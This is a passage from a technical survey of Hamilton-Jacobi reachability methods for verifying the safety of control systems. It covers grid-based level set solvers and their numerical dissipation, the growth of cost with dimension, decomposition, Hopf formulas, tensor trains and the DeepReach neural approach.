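h₁ = (1 − x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (1 − x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The function h₁ certifies states from which the point can pass above the obstacle, and h₂ certifies those from which it can pass below. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the maximum of two viscosity control barrier functions with the same α is also one. For h₁ and h₂, the maximum is (1 − x₁ + |x₂|)/√2, which is the value function found earlier for states near the centre line, including its kink. The minimum would not work because it is positive in a wedge that narrows to a tip at (1, 0), and a point that always moves right has to leave this wedge.

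Their results also show that if the value function V no longer changes with the horizon, then max{0, V} is a viscosity control barrier function for every suitable α, because the control can keep V from falling by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

Reachability could therefore provide the missing method for constructing h. An engineer would compute a control barrier value function over increasingly long horizons and use its limit as h. Hirsch and colleagues expect this limit to certify the largest viable subset of the allowed states, but say that making the approach precise requires further work. Their theory also doesn't include disturbances, so its guarantees apply to the viability kernel, not the discriminating kernel.

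## Solving the equation on a grid, and why the cost explodes

Few value functions can be written as formulas, so the usual solver stores V as a table of numbers, one for each point of a grid over the state space. *Level set methods*, the standard algorithms for filling in this table, start at the final time T, where V equals l, and work backwards in small steps. *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (Mitchell, 2007) documents the MATLAB software on which much later reachability code is based.

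### One time step

Let τ = T − t be the time left. Leaving aside the minimum with l for now, the equation is ∂V/∂τ = H(x, ∇V), so a step of length Δτ changes each stored value by about Δτ·H. To evaluate H, the solver has to estimate the gradient from neighbouring grid points. With one state variable and grid spacing Δx, there are two simple estimates:

p⁻ = (V here − V on the left)/Δx and p⁺ = (V on the right − V here)/Δx.

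The slopes p⁻ and p⁺ nearly agree where V is smooth but differ at a kink. For example, the signed distance to the failure interval [0, 1] has a kink at the interval's midpoint, where p⁻ = −1 and p⁺ = 1.

Mitchell and colleagues replace these simple differences with a fifth-order estimate called WENO (weighted essentially non-oscillatory). It fits curves through several overlapping groups of neighbouring points and averages the curves' slopes, giving little weight to any group that spans a kink, because a curve fitted across a kink produces false ripples. WENO is more accurate but slower. On a Pentium 4, Mitchell measured 2,585 seconds for WENO with a third-order time step, compared with 140 seconds for first-order methods. He finds that moving from first to second order usually brings the largest improvement.

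The obvious next move is to evaluate H at the average of p⁻ and p⁺, but this is unstable. Suppose small errors alternate between positive and negative from one grid point to the next. They cancel out of the average slope, so nothing damps them. The *Lax-Friedrichs* Hamiltonian adds a term that does:

Ĥ = H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + α·(p⁺ − p⁻)/2.

Here α is at least the fastest rate at which H changes with the slope. With several state variables, each has its own such term. The difference p⁺ − p⁻ is positive in a valley and negative on a peak, so the term fills valleys and lowers peaks, which flattens the zigzag. This smoothing is called dissipation, and it resembles the small smoothing term that gave viscosity solutions their name.

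The simplest time step adds Δτ·Ĥ to every stored value. Mitchell and colleagues use a more accurate second- or third-order Runge-Kutta scheme. The second-order version takes two simple steps in a row and averages the result with the starting values. Finally, the solver replaces each new value with l wherever l is lower. For the 2005 form of the equation, with min{0, H}, it instead sets any positive change in V to zero.

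The step can't be arbitrarily long. Each update uses only nearby points, so the solution must not travel further than one cell in a simple step. The limit is

Δτ ≤ 1/(α₁/Δx₁ + … + αₙ/Δxₙ).

For the undisturbed braking car, a grid with 101 points per axis, covering gaps from 0 to 50 metres and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, has spacings of 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s. The gap changes at up to 20 m/s and the speed at up to 10 m/s², so the longest time step is 1/(40 + 50) = 1/90 of a second, and a 2-second horizon takes at least 180 steps. Halving both spacings would double the number of steps and roughly quadruple the number of points.

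### How a grid solution can miss unsafe states

Dissipation makes the scheme stable, but it can also shrink the computed tube. Recall the point that moves right at a controlled speed between 1 and 2 and must avoid [0, 1]. Its Hamiltonian is p for negative slopes and 2p for positive ones, so α = 2 is large enough everywhere. Use simple differences, points ½ apart and steps of ¼ second, the longest the limit allows. To the left of the target's middle, the update then becomes

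new V = ¾·(V on the right) + ¼·(V on the left).

After 12 steps, or 3 seconds, the computed value at −2.5 is about 0.05. The true value is −0.5, so the solver labels this state safe even though failure from it is certain. The left edge of the computed tube is at about −2.4 instead of −3.

Choosing α separately at each grid point reduces the error. Left of the target, H changes only at rate 1, and with α = 1 the computed edge moves to about −2.8. A finer grid or a higher-order gradient would help further. The toolbox offers several such local choices of α, but Mitchell warns that the least dissipative one can be unstable and may not converge to the viscosity solution. He says overestimating α rounds off sharp corners but is "otherwise safe", meaning numerically stable. In a safety analysis, however, that rounding can make an unsafe region disappear from the computed result.

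The direction of the error depends on the shape of V. Dissipation raises V in a valley, which can make an unsafe state look safe, and lowers it on a peak, which errs on the side of caution. Valleys are common where the control has two equally good ways to escape. For the point that can steer above or below a rectangular obstacle, V has a valley along the centre line, so dissipation tends to blunt the tip of the triangular unsafe region. Small features can disappear. Mitchell advises making important features at least three to five cells wide, so a post half a metre across needs a grid spacing of about 10 to 17 centimetres.

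These schemes are designed to be accurate, but they don't guarantee which side the error falls on. Engineers can therefore treat states with slightly positive V as unsafe too, but they have to choose the margin. The maximum error of about one cell width in the aircraft game doesn't bound the error in other problems.

### The arithmetic of dimension

Every additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. The table below assumes 101 points per axis, 8 bytes per value and a hypothetical computer that updates a billion points per second.

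| State variables | Values | Memory for one copy of V | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.8 gigabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes | 11 seconds |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10¹² | 8.5 terabytes | 18 minutes |
| 9 | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 million terabytes | 35 years |

A calculation takes hundreds of such updates, and the solver also needs memory for the slopes. If it stores both one-sided slopes for every axis at once, six variables require 12 more arrays of 8.5 terabytes each. A coarser grid reduces these demands but is less accurate. With 21 points per axis, a six-variable table takes about 0.7 gigabytes, but each cell is five times as wide, so the grid can miss much larger features.

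In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with one to three variables interactively. Four or five variables were slow but feasible on computers with enough memory. By 2017, according to Bansal and colleagues, the C++ library BEACLS could run parts of the calculation in parallel on graphics processors. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) describes a more recent package for graphics processors that uses the same kinds of upwind differences, Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonians and Runge-Kutta steps.

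Faster hardware makes larger grids practical, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 101 points per axis, a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory can handle only about one and a half more variables.

### Splitting a system into parts

Some systems can be solved exactly as several smaller ones. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) covers systems made of *self-contained subsystems*. Each subsystem's motion depends only on its own variables and the inputs, but subsystems may share variables and inputs.

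Their simplest example is a car that drives at constant speed v and controls its turn rate u:

x' = v cos θ, y' = v sin θ, θ' = u.

The pairs (x, θ) and (y, θ) are self-contained subsystems, because neither x' nor y' depends on the other position. Suppose the obstacle is the square |x| ≤ 0.5, |y| ≤ 0.5. A steering signal keeps the car out of the square at time T if it keeps either x or y out of its interval at that time, whatever happens to the other coordinate. The exact-time unsafe set is therefore the intersection of the two sets computed in two dimensions, each extended to all values of the missing coordinate.

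With 251 points per axis, the three-dimensional calculation took Chen and colleagues about 80 minutes on an Intel Core i7-2600K with 16 gigabytes of memory. The two smaller calculations took about 30 seconds, and the plotted results were indistinguishable. Lower-dimensional calculations have less numerical dissipation, so the recombined set can be slightly more accurate.

Recombining works less well when keeping each subsystem safe requires a different input from the same control. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres from an obstacle, with a truck 5 metres behind it at the same speed. The car can stop in 20 metres, so it can avoid the obstacle. It can also avoid the truck by continuing at 20 m/s while the truck brakes. But if the truck brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, so the car cannot avoid both. Each subsystem is safe on its own, so the union of their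 unsafe sets omits this dangerous state.

For exact-time sets without a disturbance, Chen and colleagues prove that recombination is exact in these cases:

| The system is in the target when | Avoiding the target | Reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| all subsystems are in their parts of it | always exact | exact if they share no control |
| at least one subsystem is in its part | exact if they share no control | always exact |

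If the subsystems share a disturbance, the results still available are generally conservative rather than exact, because each subsystem's calculation can use a different worst-case disturbance, while the real system experiences only one.

Tubes are harder to recombine because they do not show when the system enters the target. Suppose the target is the square where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and a point starts at (−1, −3) and moves at speed 1 in both x and y. Its x coordinate is within the target's range from t = 1 to t = 2 seconds, and its y coordinate from t = 3 to t = 4. The start is therefore in both subsystem tubes, and so in their intersection, even though the point never enters the square. This error is cautious if the square is an obstacle, but if the square is a goal, the intersection wrongly includes a start from which the point never reaches it.

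Chen and colleagues therefore recombine the exact-time sets at each moment and take the union over time. For a goal without a disturbance, this gives the exact tube. For an obstacle, they claim that it does so whenever none of the exact-time sets is empty, but that condition is not sufficient. In the earlier example, a point moving at a speed between 1 and 2 is certain to enter [0, 1] within 3 seconds from −2, but there is no single moment at which it is inside under every control. Suppose there is also a second failure interval, [10, 11], and the speed falls smoothly to zero between 5 and 10, so that the point stays still in the second interval. Every exact-time set then contains [10, 11], so none is empty, yet the union still omits −2. The proof mistakenly treats entry under one control signal as entry under all of them.

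This affects how much their high-dimensional results establish. They split a six-variable acrobatic quadrotor into two overlapping four-variable subsystems, which reduces storage from 8.5 terabytes to about 1.7 gigabytes with 101 grid points per axis. The exact-time sets are sound, apart from numerical error. But the tube for avoiding a box is the union of those sets, and the theorem does not guarantee that the union includes every unsafe state. They also split a ten-variable quadrotor near hover into parts with four, four and two variables, with separate controls and disturbances. The target in this example is a goal, so omitting some states from the union makes the result conservative rather than unsafe.

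The larger limitation is that many systems do not separate in this way. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls the need for self-contained subsystems "a strong assumption". The two-aircraft game does not satisfy it in relative coordinates, because x' contains u·y and y' contains −u·x. When a split is only approximate, recombining the parts usually adds errors, so *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (2022) flags some cells for further testing after reconstruction.

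### Projection and warm starting

Projection drops variables instead of solving for them separately. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that treat the missing variables as disturbances, which keeps the error in a chosen direction. For the braking car, keeping only the gap would mean letting the speed take any value from 0 to 20 m/s at each instant. With a 3-second horizon, every gap of up to 60 metres would count as unsafe, even for a stationary car. The choice of variables to drop matters because a result this cautious is nearly useless.

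Warm starting reuses an earlier value function when the problem changes slightly, for example when a drone picks up a load. It can reduce the number of time steps but still needs the whole grid.

### A large table can hold a simple function

The curse of dimensionality comes from storing a function on a full grid, however simple the function is. For the undisturbed braking car, with enough time to stop, a grid with 101 points per axis stores 10,201 numbers to represent the function r − v²/20.

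The gap can be far wider in high dimensions. Suppose a disturbance can push a nine-variable state in any direction at speeds up to 1, there is no control, and the failure set is the ball of radius 1 around the origin. If ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, the value function is

V = max{‖x‖ − τ, 0} − 1.

The disturbance moves the state straight towards the centre, where l has its minimum value of −1. The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, while the grid would need about 10¹⁸ values.

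Not every value function is this simple. Obstacles, switches in the optimal control and kinks can all add detail, and Hamilton-Jacobi theory does not guarantee that a value function has a short description. Researchers who want to go beyond the grid assume that their systems have enough structure to exploit, using formulas that give V at one state at a time, compressed tables or neural networks.

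## Solving without a grid: Hopf formulas and low-rank tensors

The formula for the nine-variable ball gives V at a single state without any table. It is a special case of the *Hopf formula*, which replaces the partial differential equation with a separate optimization problem for each state. The Hopf formula requires a convex target function, meaning one whose graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, and dynamics that do not depend on the state or can be made so by a change of variables. Tensor trains instead keep the table but store it in compressed form.

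### Planes that rise and fall

If f depends only on the inputs, the Hamiltonian H(p) depends only on the gradient p, and the equation for exact-time sets is ∂V/∂τ = H(∇V), where τ is the time left. A plane with slope p has gradient p everywhere, so it solves this equation if it rises or falls at the constant rate H(p).

A convex target function J is the upper envelope of all the planes that touch its graph from below. The *convex conjugate* J* gives the height of each plane:

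J*(p) = max over x of { p·x − J(x) }.

The plane p·x − J*(p) touches the graph of J without crossing it. If every plane moves at its own rate for τ seconds, the highest plane at x gives the value there:

φ(x, τ) = max over p of { p·x − J*(p) + τ·H(p) },

where φ(x, τ) is V with τ seconds left. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, state that the formula requires only a convex J and a continuous H. They put a minus sign in front of the last term because their Hamiltonian has the opposite sign.

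For example, let x' = u in n dimensions, where u can point in any direction with length at most 1 and steers towards the unit ball. Let J(x) = (|x|² − 1)/2. Then J*(p) = (|p|² + 1)/2 and H(p) = −|p|, so the formula becomes

φ(x, τ) = max over p of { p·x − |p|²/2 − ½ − τ|p| }.

The best p points in the direction of x and has length max(|x| − τ, 0). Substituting it gives

φ(x, τ) = (max(|x| − τ, 0)² − 1)/2.

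This is zero or less when |x| ≤ 1 + τ, so the ball grows to radius 1 + τ. At the point (3, 4) with 2 seconds left, the best p is (1.8, 2.4) and the value is 4. The best p is also the gradient of the value function, so the optimal input points in the opposite direction and is (−0.6, −0.8). A controller can use this gradient without estimating it from neighbouring grid points.

If the input steers away from the ball instead, H(p) = |p| and the value is ((|x| + τ)² − 1)/2. The exact-time set is a ball of radius 1 − τ, which disappears after one second. At the centre, every direction of escape is equally good, so every direction of p is too, and the value function has a kink there.

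The maximization in this second case can have several local maxima, so a numerical solver may stop below the global one. Its result is still a lower bound on the true value, because each moving plane solves the equation exactly and starts at or below J, so by the comparison principle it stays at or below the true value. With a failure target, an underestimate can only make the result more cautious, and a single p with a positive result proves that the control can keep the system out of the target at the final time. With a goal target, an underestimate is dangerous because it can make an unreachable goal look reachable.

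### How fast one evaluation is

Darbon and Osher solve the maximization with a *splitting* algorithm. It alternates between a subproblem that contains J* and another that contains H, and adjusts them until their solutions agree. For many common functions, each subproblem has a simple solution. In the ball example, the solution to one subproblem is to shorten a vector by a fixed length, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that.

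Tests in 4, 8, 12 and 16 dimensions averaged the method's running time over a million random evaluations on one core of a laptop. The fastest problem took about 0.06 microseconds per evaluation in 4 dimensions and 0.09 in 16. The slowest took 20 microseconds in 4 dimensions and 690 in 16. Each state's value is computed without its neighbours' values, so states can be evaluated in parallel. On a machine with 16 cores, this cut the time for one 16-dimensional problem from 0.32 to 0.022 milliseconds.

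These times suggest polynomial growth with the dimension, but Darbon and Osher do not prove it. Their test problems are also simple. Most of the Hamiltonians are norms of p, which describe sets growing outwards with no opponent and no drift (motion without any input).

The speed applies to individual states, which is what a controller needs when it checks its current position. Computing the whole tube is still slow. At 0.1 microseconds per state, filling a six-variable table with 101 points per axis would take about 29 hours.

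A target made of several convex pieces is not convex, but the formula can still help if every input steers the system towards the target. Darbon and Osher solve the problem for each piece and take the smallest value at each state. This does not work when the control has to avoid the pieces, for the same reason that decomposition fails for the car between the obstacle and the truck.

### Linear dynamics

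The dynamics of most systems depend on the state. For the braking car, the gap changes at the rate −v, so its Hamiltonian depends on v. For linear dynamics x' = Mx + Nu + Ed, where M, N and E are matrices, a change of variables removes this dependence. Replace the current state with the state the system would reach at time T if all inputs were zero from now on:

z = e^{(T − s)M}·x(s).

The predicted state z changes only when an input acts, so its dynamics depend on time and the inputs but not on z. At time T, z equals x, so the target function stays the same. In the Hopf formula, the integral of the Hamiltonian over the remaining time then replaces τ·H(p).

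With σ seconds left, the predicted gap for the car is r − σv, and braking at 10 m/s² raises it at a rate of 10σ. At 20 m/s with 2 seconds left, the predicted gap is r − 40. Braking adds the integral of 10σ from 0 to 2, which is 20, so the value is r − 20, as before. The calculation needs only one plane here because the target function is the plane J = r.

*Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Time-dependent Non-convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Chow, Darbon and colleagues) applies this version to linear systems with ellipsoidal bounds on the control and the disturbance. The solver changes one component of p at a time and replaces the integral with a sum over steps of 0.02 seconds. When there is a disturbance, it repeats the search from 20 random starting points.

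| Test on a 1.7 GHz laptop processor | Time per state |
|---|---|
| 2 variables, no disturbance | 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds |
| 2 variables, with a disturbance, all 20 searches | 4 to 10 milliseconds |
| 3 variables, no disturbance | 7 to 9 milliseconds |
| 6 variables, no disturbance | 56 milliseconds |

The systems differ in more than dimension, so the table does not isolate how computation grows with dimension. In two dimensions, the results nearly matched a Lax-Friedrichs grid solution and had sharper corners, because the Hopf formula has no dissipation to round them off.

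Pursuit with several vehicles is a natural application of grid-free methods because each extra vehicle adds state variables. *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017), by Kirchner and colleagues, sets up one joint game between a team of pursuers and an evader. It leaves extension to certain classes of nonlinear systems for future work.

### When the order of moves matters

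The integral in the formula adds up the Hamiltonian over time, so it does not account for the order in which the control and the disturbance act. The formula can therefore give the wrong answer in a game.

Suppose a boat on a line has to end within 1 metre of the origin after 4 seconds. Only the engine acts during the first 2 seconds, and only the current acts during the last 2, each at speeds up to 1 m/s. If the boat starts at the origin, the current can push it to 2 metres away after the engine has stopped. With J = (x² − 1)/2, the true value is therefore 1.5. But the Hamiltonian is −|p| for the first 2 seconds and |p| for the last 2, so its integral is zero and the Hopf formula gives J(0) = −½, which wrongly implies that the boat is certain to succeed. If the current acts first, the engine can undo its effect and the formula is correct.

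The error is in the same direction as before, because the planes still lie at or below the true value. Chow and colleagues add a technical condition, called pseudo-convexity, for time-dependent Hamiltonians that are not convex. Searching from 20 starting points does not replace this condition, because more searches help find the formula's largest value, but that value may itself be wrong, as the boat example shows.

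In the simpler game x' = u + d, the original Hopf formula is valid because the Hamiltonian is continuous and depends only on the gradient p. *Hopf's Formula for Lipschitz Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations with Concave-Convex Hamiltonian* (Ha, 1998) extends the formula to Hamiltonians that are concave in some components of p and convex in the others.

| Dynamics, with a convex J | Status of the formula |
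|---|---|
| Depend only on the inputs | Proved, including for games |
| Linear, without an opponent | Proved |
| Linear, with an opponent | Proved under an extra condition |
| Nonlinear | Related formulas are partly conjectural |

### From exact times to tubes

The cost in the Hopf formula depends only on the final state, so the formula gives reachable sets for an exact time, not tubes. If the dynamics depend only on the inputs, we can get tubes from the freezing argument, which replaces H(p) with min{0, H(p)}. The formula still applies because min{0, H(p)} is a continuous function of p.

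The point that moves right at a controlled speed between 1 and 2 shows how this works. Its target function |x − ½| − ½ has the conjugate J*(p) = p/2 + ½ for p between −1 and 1, and infinity elsewhere. The Hamiltonian is p for negative slopes and 2p for positive ones. The expression to maximize consists of straight pieces that meet at p = 0, so only the slopes −1, 0 and 1 can be best. With 3 seconds left, they give

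V = max{ −x − 3, −½, x − 1 }.

This is zero or less from −3 to 1, which is the correct tube. Without the freezing term, the last entry is x + 5, which gives the empty exact-time set found earlier.

Drift prevents this shortcut because it makes the sign of H depend on the state as well as on p. The term min{0, H} therefore still contains the state after the change of variables. Freezing the predicted state would also not freeze the real system, since a coasting car keeps moving while its predicted state stays constant.

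The alternative is to evaluate the formula for many final times and take the smallest value. For the car at 20 m/s, the value for a final time τ is r − 20τ + 5τ², which reaches its minimum of r − 20 at 2 seconds. This gives the correct tube because full braking is the best control for every final time up to 2 seconds. If different final times require different controls, the resulting union of exact-time sets can miss unsafe states.

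The value function that Chow and colleagues use depends on a trajectory only through its final state, so it identifies the states from which a system can be in the target at time t. They describe these as the states that can reach the target "at or before time t", which is correct only if a system that arrives early can stay in the target or be back in it at time t.

Lee and Tomlin derived a related formula for reach-avoid problems. Hopf-Lax-type formulas minimize over states instead of slopes. When one input steers towards the target, speeds are at most 1 and there are no constraints, the value at x is the smallest J(y) among the points y within distance τ of x. This version does not require J to be convex, although a nonconvex J makes the minimum harder to find.

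### Treating nonlinearity as an opponent

Replacing a nonlinear system with a linear one can make unsafe states appear safe. Suppose air resistance adds 0.005v² m/s² to the braking car's deceleration, so that v' = u − 0.005v². For speeds up to 20 m/s, a simple linear approximation of the drag is 0.1v. It is exact at 0 and 20 m/s but too high in between, with a maximum error of 0.5 m/s² at 10 m/s.

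With the true drag, the car needs 18.2 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The linear model predicts 17.7, so it labels some unsafe gaps as safe. To correct this, add an input e between 0 and 0.5 and let an adversary choose it:

v' = u − 0.1v + e.

The real car always behaves like this model for some choice of e, so a control that succeeds against every e also succeeds on the real car. The model is linear, and its worst-case stopping distance is 18.5 metres, a conservative estimate for the real car.

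Sharpless, Chow and Herbert use this principle in *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error* (2024). The value of the linear game bounds the true value from one side, so they call it an envelope. When the target is a goal, the error opposes the control, so the computed set omits some states from which the control could reach the goal.

The result is more conservative when the linear model has to cover a larger region. For speeds up to 40 m/s, the linear drag becomes 0.2v and the error can reach 2 m/s². The predicted stopping distance from 20 m/s then rises to 18.9 metres for the same car. The result is also conservative because the adversary can apply the largest error at every moment, while the real error depends on the speed and is often much smaller. The guarantee holds only while the system stays in the region where the error bound is valid.

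Augmenting the state with functions such as v² can reduce the error, because a linear model can then fit the motion more closely. Each added variable would multiply the size of a grid by about 100, but it adds only one component to p in the Hopf formula. However, the new game still has an opponent and a time-dependent Hamiltonian, so the problem in the boat example can still occur.

Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, look for coordinates in which the drift is exactly linear. These coordinates are called *Koopman eigenfunctions*, and each grows or decays at a fixed exponential rate when no input acts. For example, take

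x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −x₂ + x₁².

The combination y = x₂ + x₁² satisfies y' = −y, so the system is linear in x₁ and y. But adding a control u to x₁' also adds 2x₁·u to y', so the control's effect depends on the state. Sutavani and Vaidya replace such state-dependent effects with their average over the region. For x₁ between 0 and 1, the factor 2x₁ becomes 1.

This average gives an approximation whose error may have either sign, so Sutavani and Vaidya also derive upper and lower bounds on the Hamiltonian. By the comparison principle, the exact solutions for these bounds enclose the true value. The computed solutions may not, because the Hopf formula can return less than the exact solution. When the target is a goal, a computed upper bound that is too low could certify states from which the system can fail to reach it. Sutavani and Vaidya treat the solution of their nonconvex Hopf problem as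 an approximation unless someone certifies that the solver found the global optimum. They also say that earlier nonlinear applications often lacked rigorous guarantees, citing Kirchner and colleagues' linearized pursuit models as an example.

*Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) handles state-dependent Hamiltonians without linearizing them. It optimizes over whole trajectories, but part of its theory is a conjecture.

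### Tensor trains

A table with d indices is called a tensor. A *tensor train* stores it as a chain of smaller tables, called cores, with one core for each state variable. To look up an entry, the computer takes one matrix from each core and multiplies them:

V(i₁, …, i_d) = G₁[i₁]·G₂[i₂]·…·G_d[i_d].

G₁[i₁] is a row of r numbers, G_d[i_d] is a column of r numbers, and each matrix between them is r × r. With n grid points per axis, the chain holds about d·n·r² numbers instead of n^d. *Approximating optimal feedback controllers of finite horizon control problems* (2021) uses this format with a separate r for each link.

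For six variables, 101 points per axis and r = 10, the two end cores have 1,010 numbers each and the other four have 10,100 each. The total is 42,420 numbers, or about 0.34 megabytes at 8 bytes each, compared with 8.5 terabytes for the full table.

The smallest r that reproduces the table is its *rank*. A sum of functions of single variables has rank 2 at most, because

a(x₁) + b(x₂) = [a(x₁), 1]·[1, b(x₂)]ᵀ,

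where ᵀ turns the row into a column. The braking car's value function r − v²/20 has this form, so 404 numbers replace its table of 10,201. The function (|x|² − 1)/2 from the ball example also has rank 2, in any number of dimensions.

In general, each link has its own rank. *Dynamical low-rank approximations of solutions to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation* (2021) explains that this is the ordinary rank of the matrix formed by arranging the table so that the variables before the link label the rows and those after it label the columns. For six variables with 101 points each, the middle rank can be as high as 101³, or about a million, in which case the tensor train saves no storage.

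The solver must also avoid building the full table. *Data-driven Tensor Train Gradient Cross Approximation for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2022) fits the tensor-train cores to the value function and its gradient at selected states. The Hopf formula could supply these data for the problems it covers, and researchers also use Hopf solutions to train neural networks.

If a calculation raises the rank, the solver can compress the tensor train again, using a number of operations proportional to d·n·r³. Raising the rank from 10 to 100 increases storage about a hundredfold and the number of operations for compression a thousandfold.

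### Why reachability is a harder case

The 2022 paper uses tensor trains partly because value functions "are usually smooth". It is reasonable to expect this in regulation problems, where the controller steers a system towards a desired state and is penalized for every deviation. But reachability value functions often have kinks, and a kink can raise the rank sharply.

The function (x₁ − x₂)² has rank 3, since it equals x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². On a grid with 101 points per axis, |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between two vehicles on a road, has rank 101, the highest possible. An approximation with a small error has lower rank, but the rank required grows much faster with accuracy than for a smooth function.

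The rank also depends on the direction of the kinks. The function |x₁| + |x₂| has kinks, but they run parallel to the axes, so its rank is 2. A change of coordinates can therefore lower the rank. With the relative position x₁ − x₂ as a single variable, the distance between the vehicles can be stored in a table with one index.

Taking a minimum causes a similar problem. The tube equation compares V with l at every step, and combining several obstacles means taking the minimum of their target functions. The functions x₁ and x₂ each have rank 1, but min{x₁, x₂} has rank 101 on the same grid if the grid points are at 1, 2, …, 101. The sum of two tensor trains has rank at most the sum of their ranks. A minimum has no such bound, so the solver has to fit a new tensor train, whose rank may not stay small.

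The published applications mostly avoid these difficulties. Gorodetsky, Karaman and Marzouk (2018) used compressed value functions for stochastic control, where random noise tends to smooth out kinks. Dolgov, Kalise and Kunisch (2021) used tensor trains to stabilize nonlinear systems. The papers from 2021 and 2022 described above also solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the version without an opponent. These results show compression can work for smooth control problems with many variables, but they do not cover the boundary of a tube in a game with a worst-case disturbance. Fitting a tensor train to sampled values also does not guarantee the sign of the error.

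## DeepReach and its successors

Unlike a tensor train, a neural network needs no table of values. In *DeepReach*, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin showed how to train one to represent the value function of a reachability problem. Their network takes a state x and a time t and returns one number, V_θ(x, t), where θ denotes its adjustable weights. True values aren't available for training on a large system, so training checks the network's outputs against the equation instead.

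### The loss and the training schedule

The training changes the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network is. DeepReach's loss has two parts:

|V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·|min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ(x, t) }|.

The first part of the loss is the error at the final time, computed only for samples with t = T, where the true value is l. The second part is the size of the *residual*, the amount by which the network violates the variational inequality at a sampled state and time. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Automatic differentiation computes ∂V_θ/∂t and ∇V_θ by applying the chain rule through the network's layers, so it needs no neighbouring grid points.

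In the earlier example, a point moves right at a controlled speed between 1 and 2 and must avoid [0, 1]. Suppose the network returns l(x) at every time. At x = 2, the point is already moving away, so l(x) is the correct value. There, ∂V/∂t + H is 2 and l − V is 0, so the residual is 0. At x = −1, the slope of V is −1 and H is −1, so the residual is −1. Training can reduce its magnitude by making V fall as the time left grows, as the true value function does there.

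The loss needs its first part because the residual is also zero for the constant −½, the false solution from the infinite-horizon case. The first part rules out that solution by penalizing wrong values at the final time.

In each iteration, the program draws 65,000 random states and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The first 10,000 iterations sample only the final time T, with λ set to zero, so the network first learns l. The next 100,000 use the full loss and follow a *curriculum* that gradually extends the sampled times backwards from T. Halfway through a curriculum for a one-second horizon, the samples cover the last half-second. This order matters because values are known only at T, and the solution at each earlier time depends on the solution just after it.

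The network has three layers with 512 units in each hidden layer. Adding three state variables gives the network three more inputs and therefore only 1,536 more weights, but it makes a grid with 101 points per axis about a million times larger.

### Why the network uses sines

Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through an *activation function*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max{0, z} for an input z. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. These jumps are a problem because the loss contains the gradient.

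For the undisturbed braking car, V = r − v²/20. If a network replaces the curve between 10 and 20 m/s with one straight piece, V is off by at most 1.25 metres. But its slope with respect to speed is −1.5 throughout instead of going from −1 to −2, so H goes from 5 to −5 instead of staying at 0. Making the pieces a tenth as wide would reduce the error in V by a factor of 100 but the error in H by only a factor of 10.

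DeepReach uses sine activation functions. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the network's gradient is as smooth as the network itself. Bansal and Tomlin also trained networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, each from five random starts, and all had mean squared errors about ten times as large as the sine network's. ReLU's gradient has jumps, but tanh and sigmoid are smooth, so jumps can't fully explain the larger errors. Earlier work on sine networks, which *DeepReach* cites, had found that smooth, non-periodic activations reproduce derivatives poorly even when the training data are dense.

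True value functions have kinks. A sine network is smooth, so it can only round them off, and it may ripple near them.

### The 2020 experiments

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 3 | 16 hours | known boundary and a grid solution |
| The same game in joint coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | known boundary |
| Two evaders and one pursuer | 9 | 20 hours | simulated trajectories |
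| Two cars in a narrow passage | 10 | 25 hours | simulated trajectories |

The Air3D test used speeds of 0.75 m/s, turn rates of up to 3 radians per second and a collision distance of 0.25 metres. This is Mitchell's standard version of the game scaled down by a factor of 20, since the turning radius again equals the collision distance. The mean squared error against the known solution was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If V is in metres, the typical error was about 1.4 centimetres. Against a grid solution with 101 points per axis, which also gives values away from the boundary, the mean squared error was 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

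The volume error of the tube was 0.43%. *DeepReach* defines it as the share of unsafe states marked safe "and vice-versa", so it is unclear how much of the error was dangerous. The paper's formula for the Hamiltonian reverses the signs of the two steering terms, which would describe an evader that seeks the collision. This is probably a misprint, since the trained tube matches the known one.

Sixteen hours on a graphics processor is too long for a problem with three variables, since Mitchell and colleagues could already solve problems of that size interactively on a grid in 2005. The method is worth using only on problems too large for a grid, and there is less evidence that it works on those.

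In the nine-variable game, a pursuer tries to make any two of the three vehicles collide, including the two evaders. The usual shortcut is to compute a tube for each pair of vehicles and take the union. This misses states in which an evader can escape the pursuer only by turning into the other evader, much as the pairwise analysis missed the car caught between an obstacle and a truck. DeepReach's tube included such states. In a simulation that started from one of them, the pursuer forced the evaders to collide. In another that started just outside the tube, the evaders narrowly escaped.

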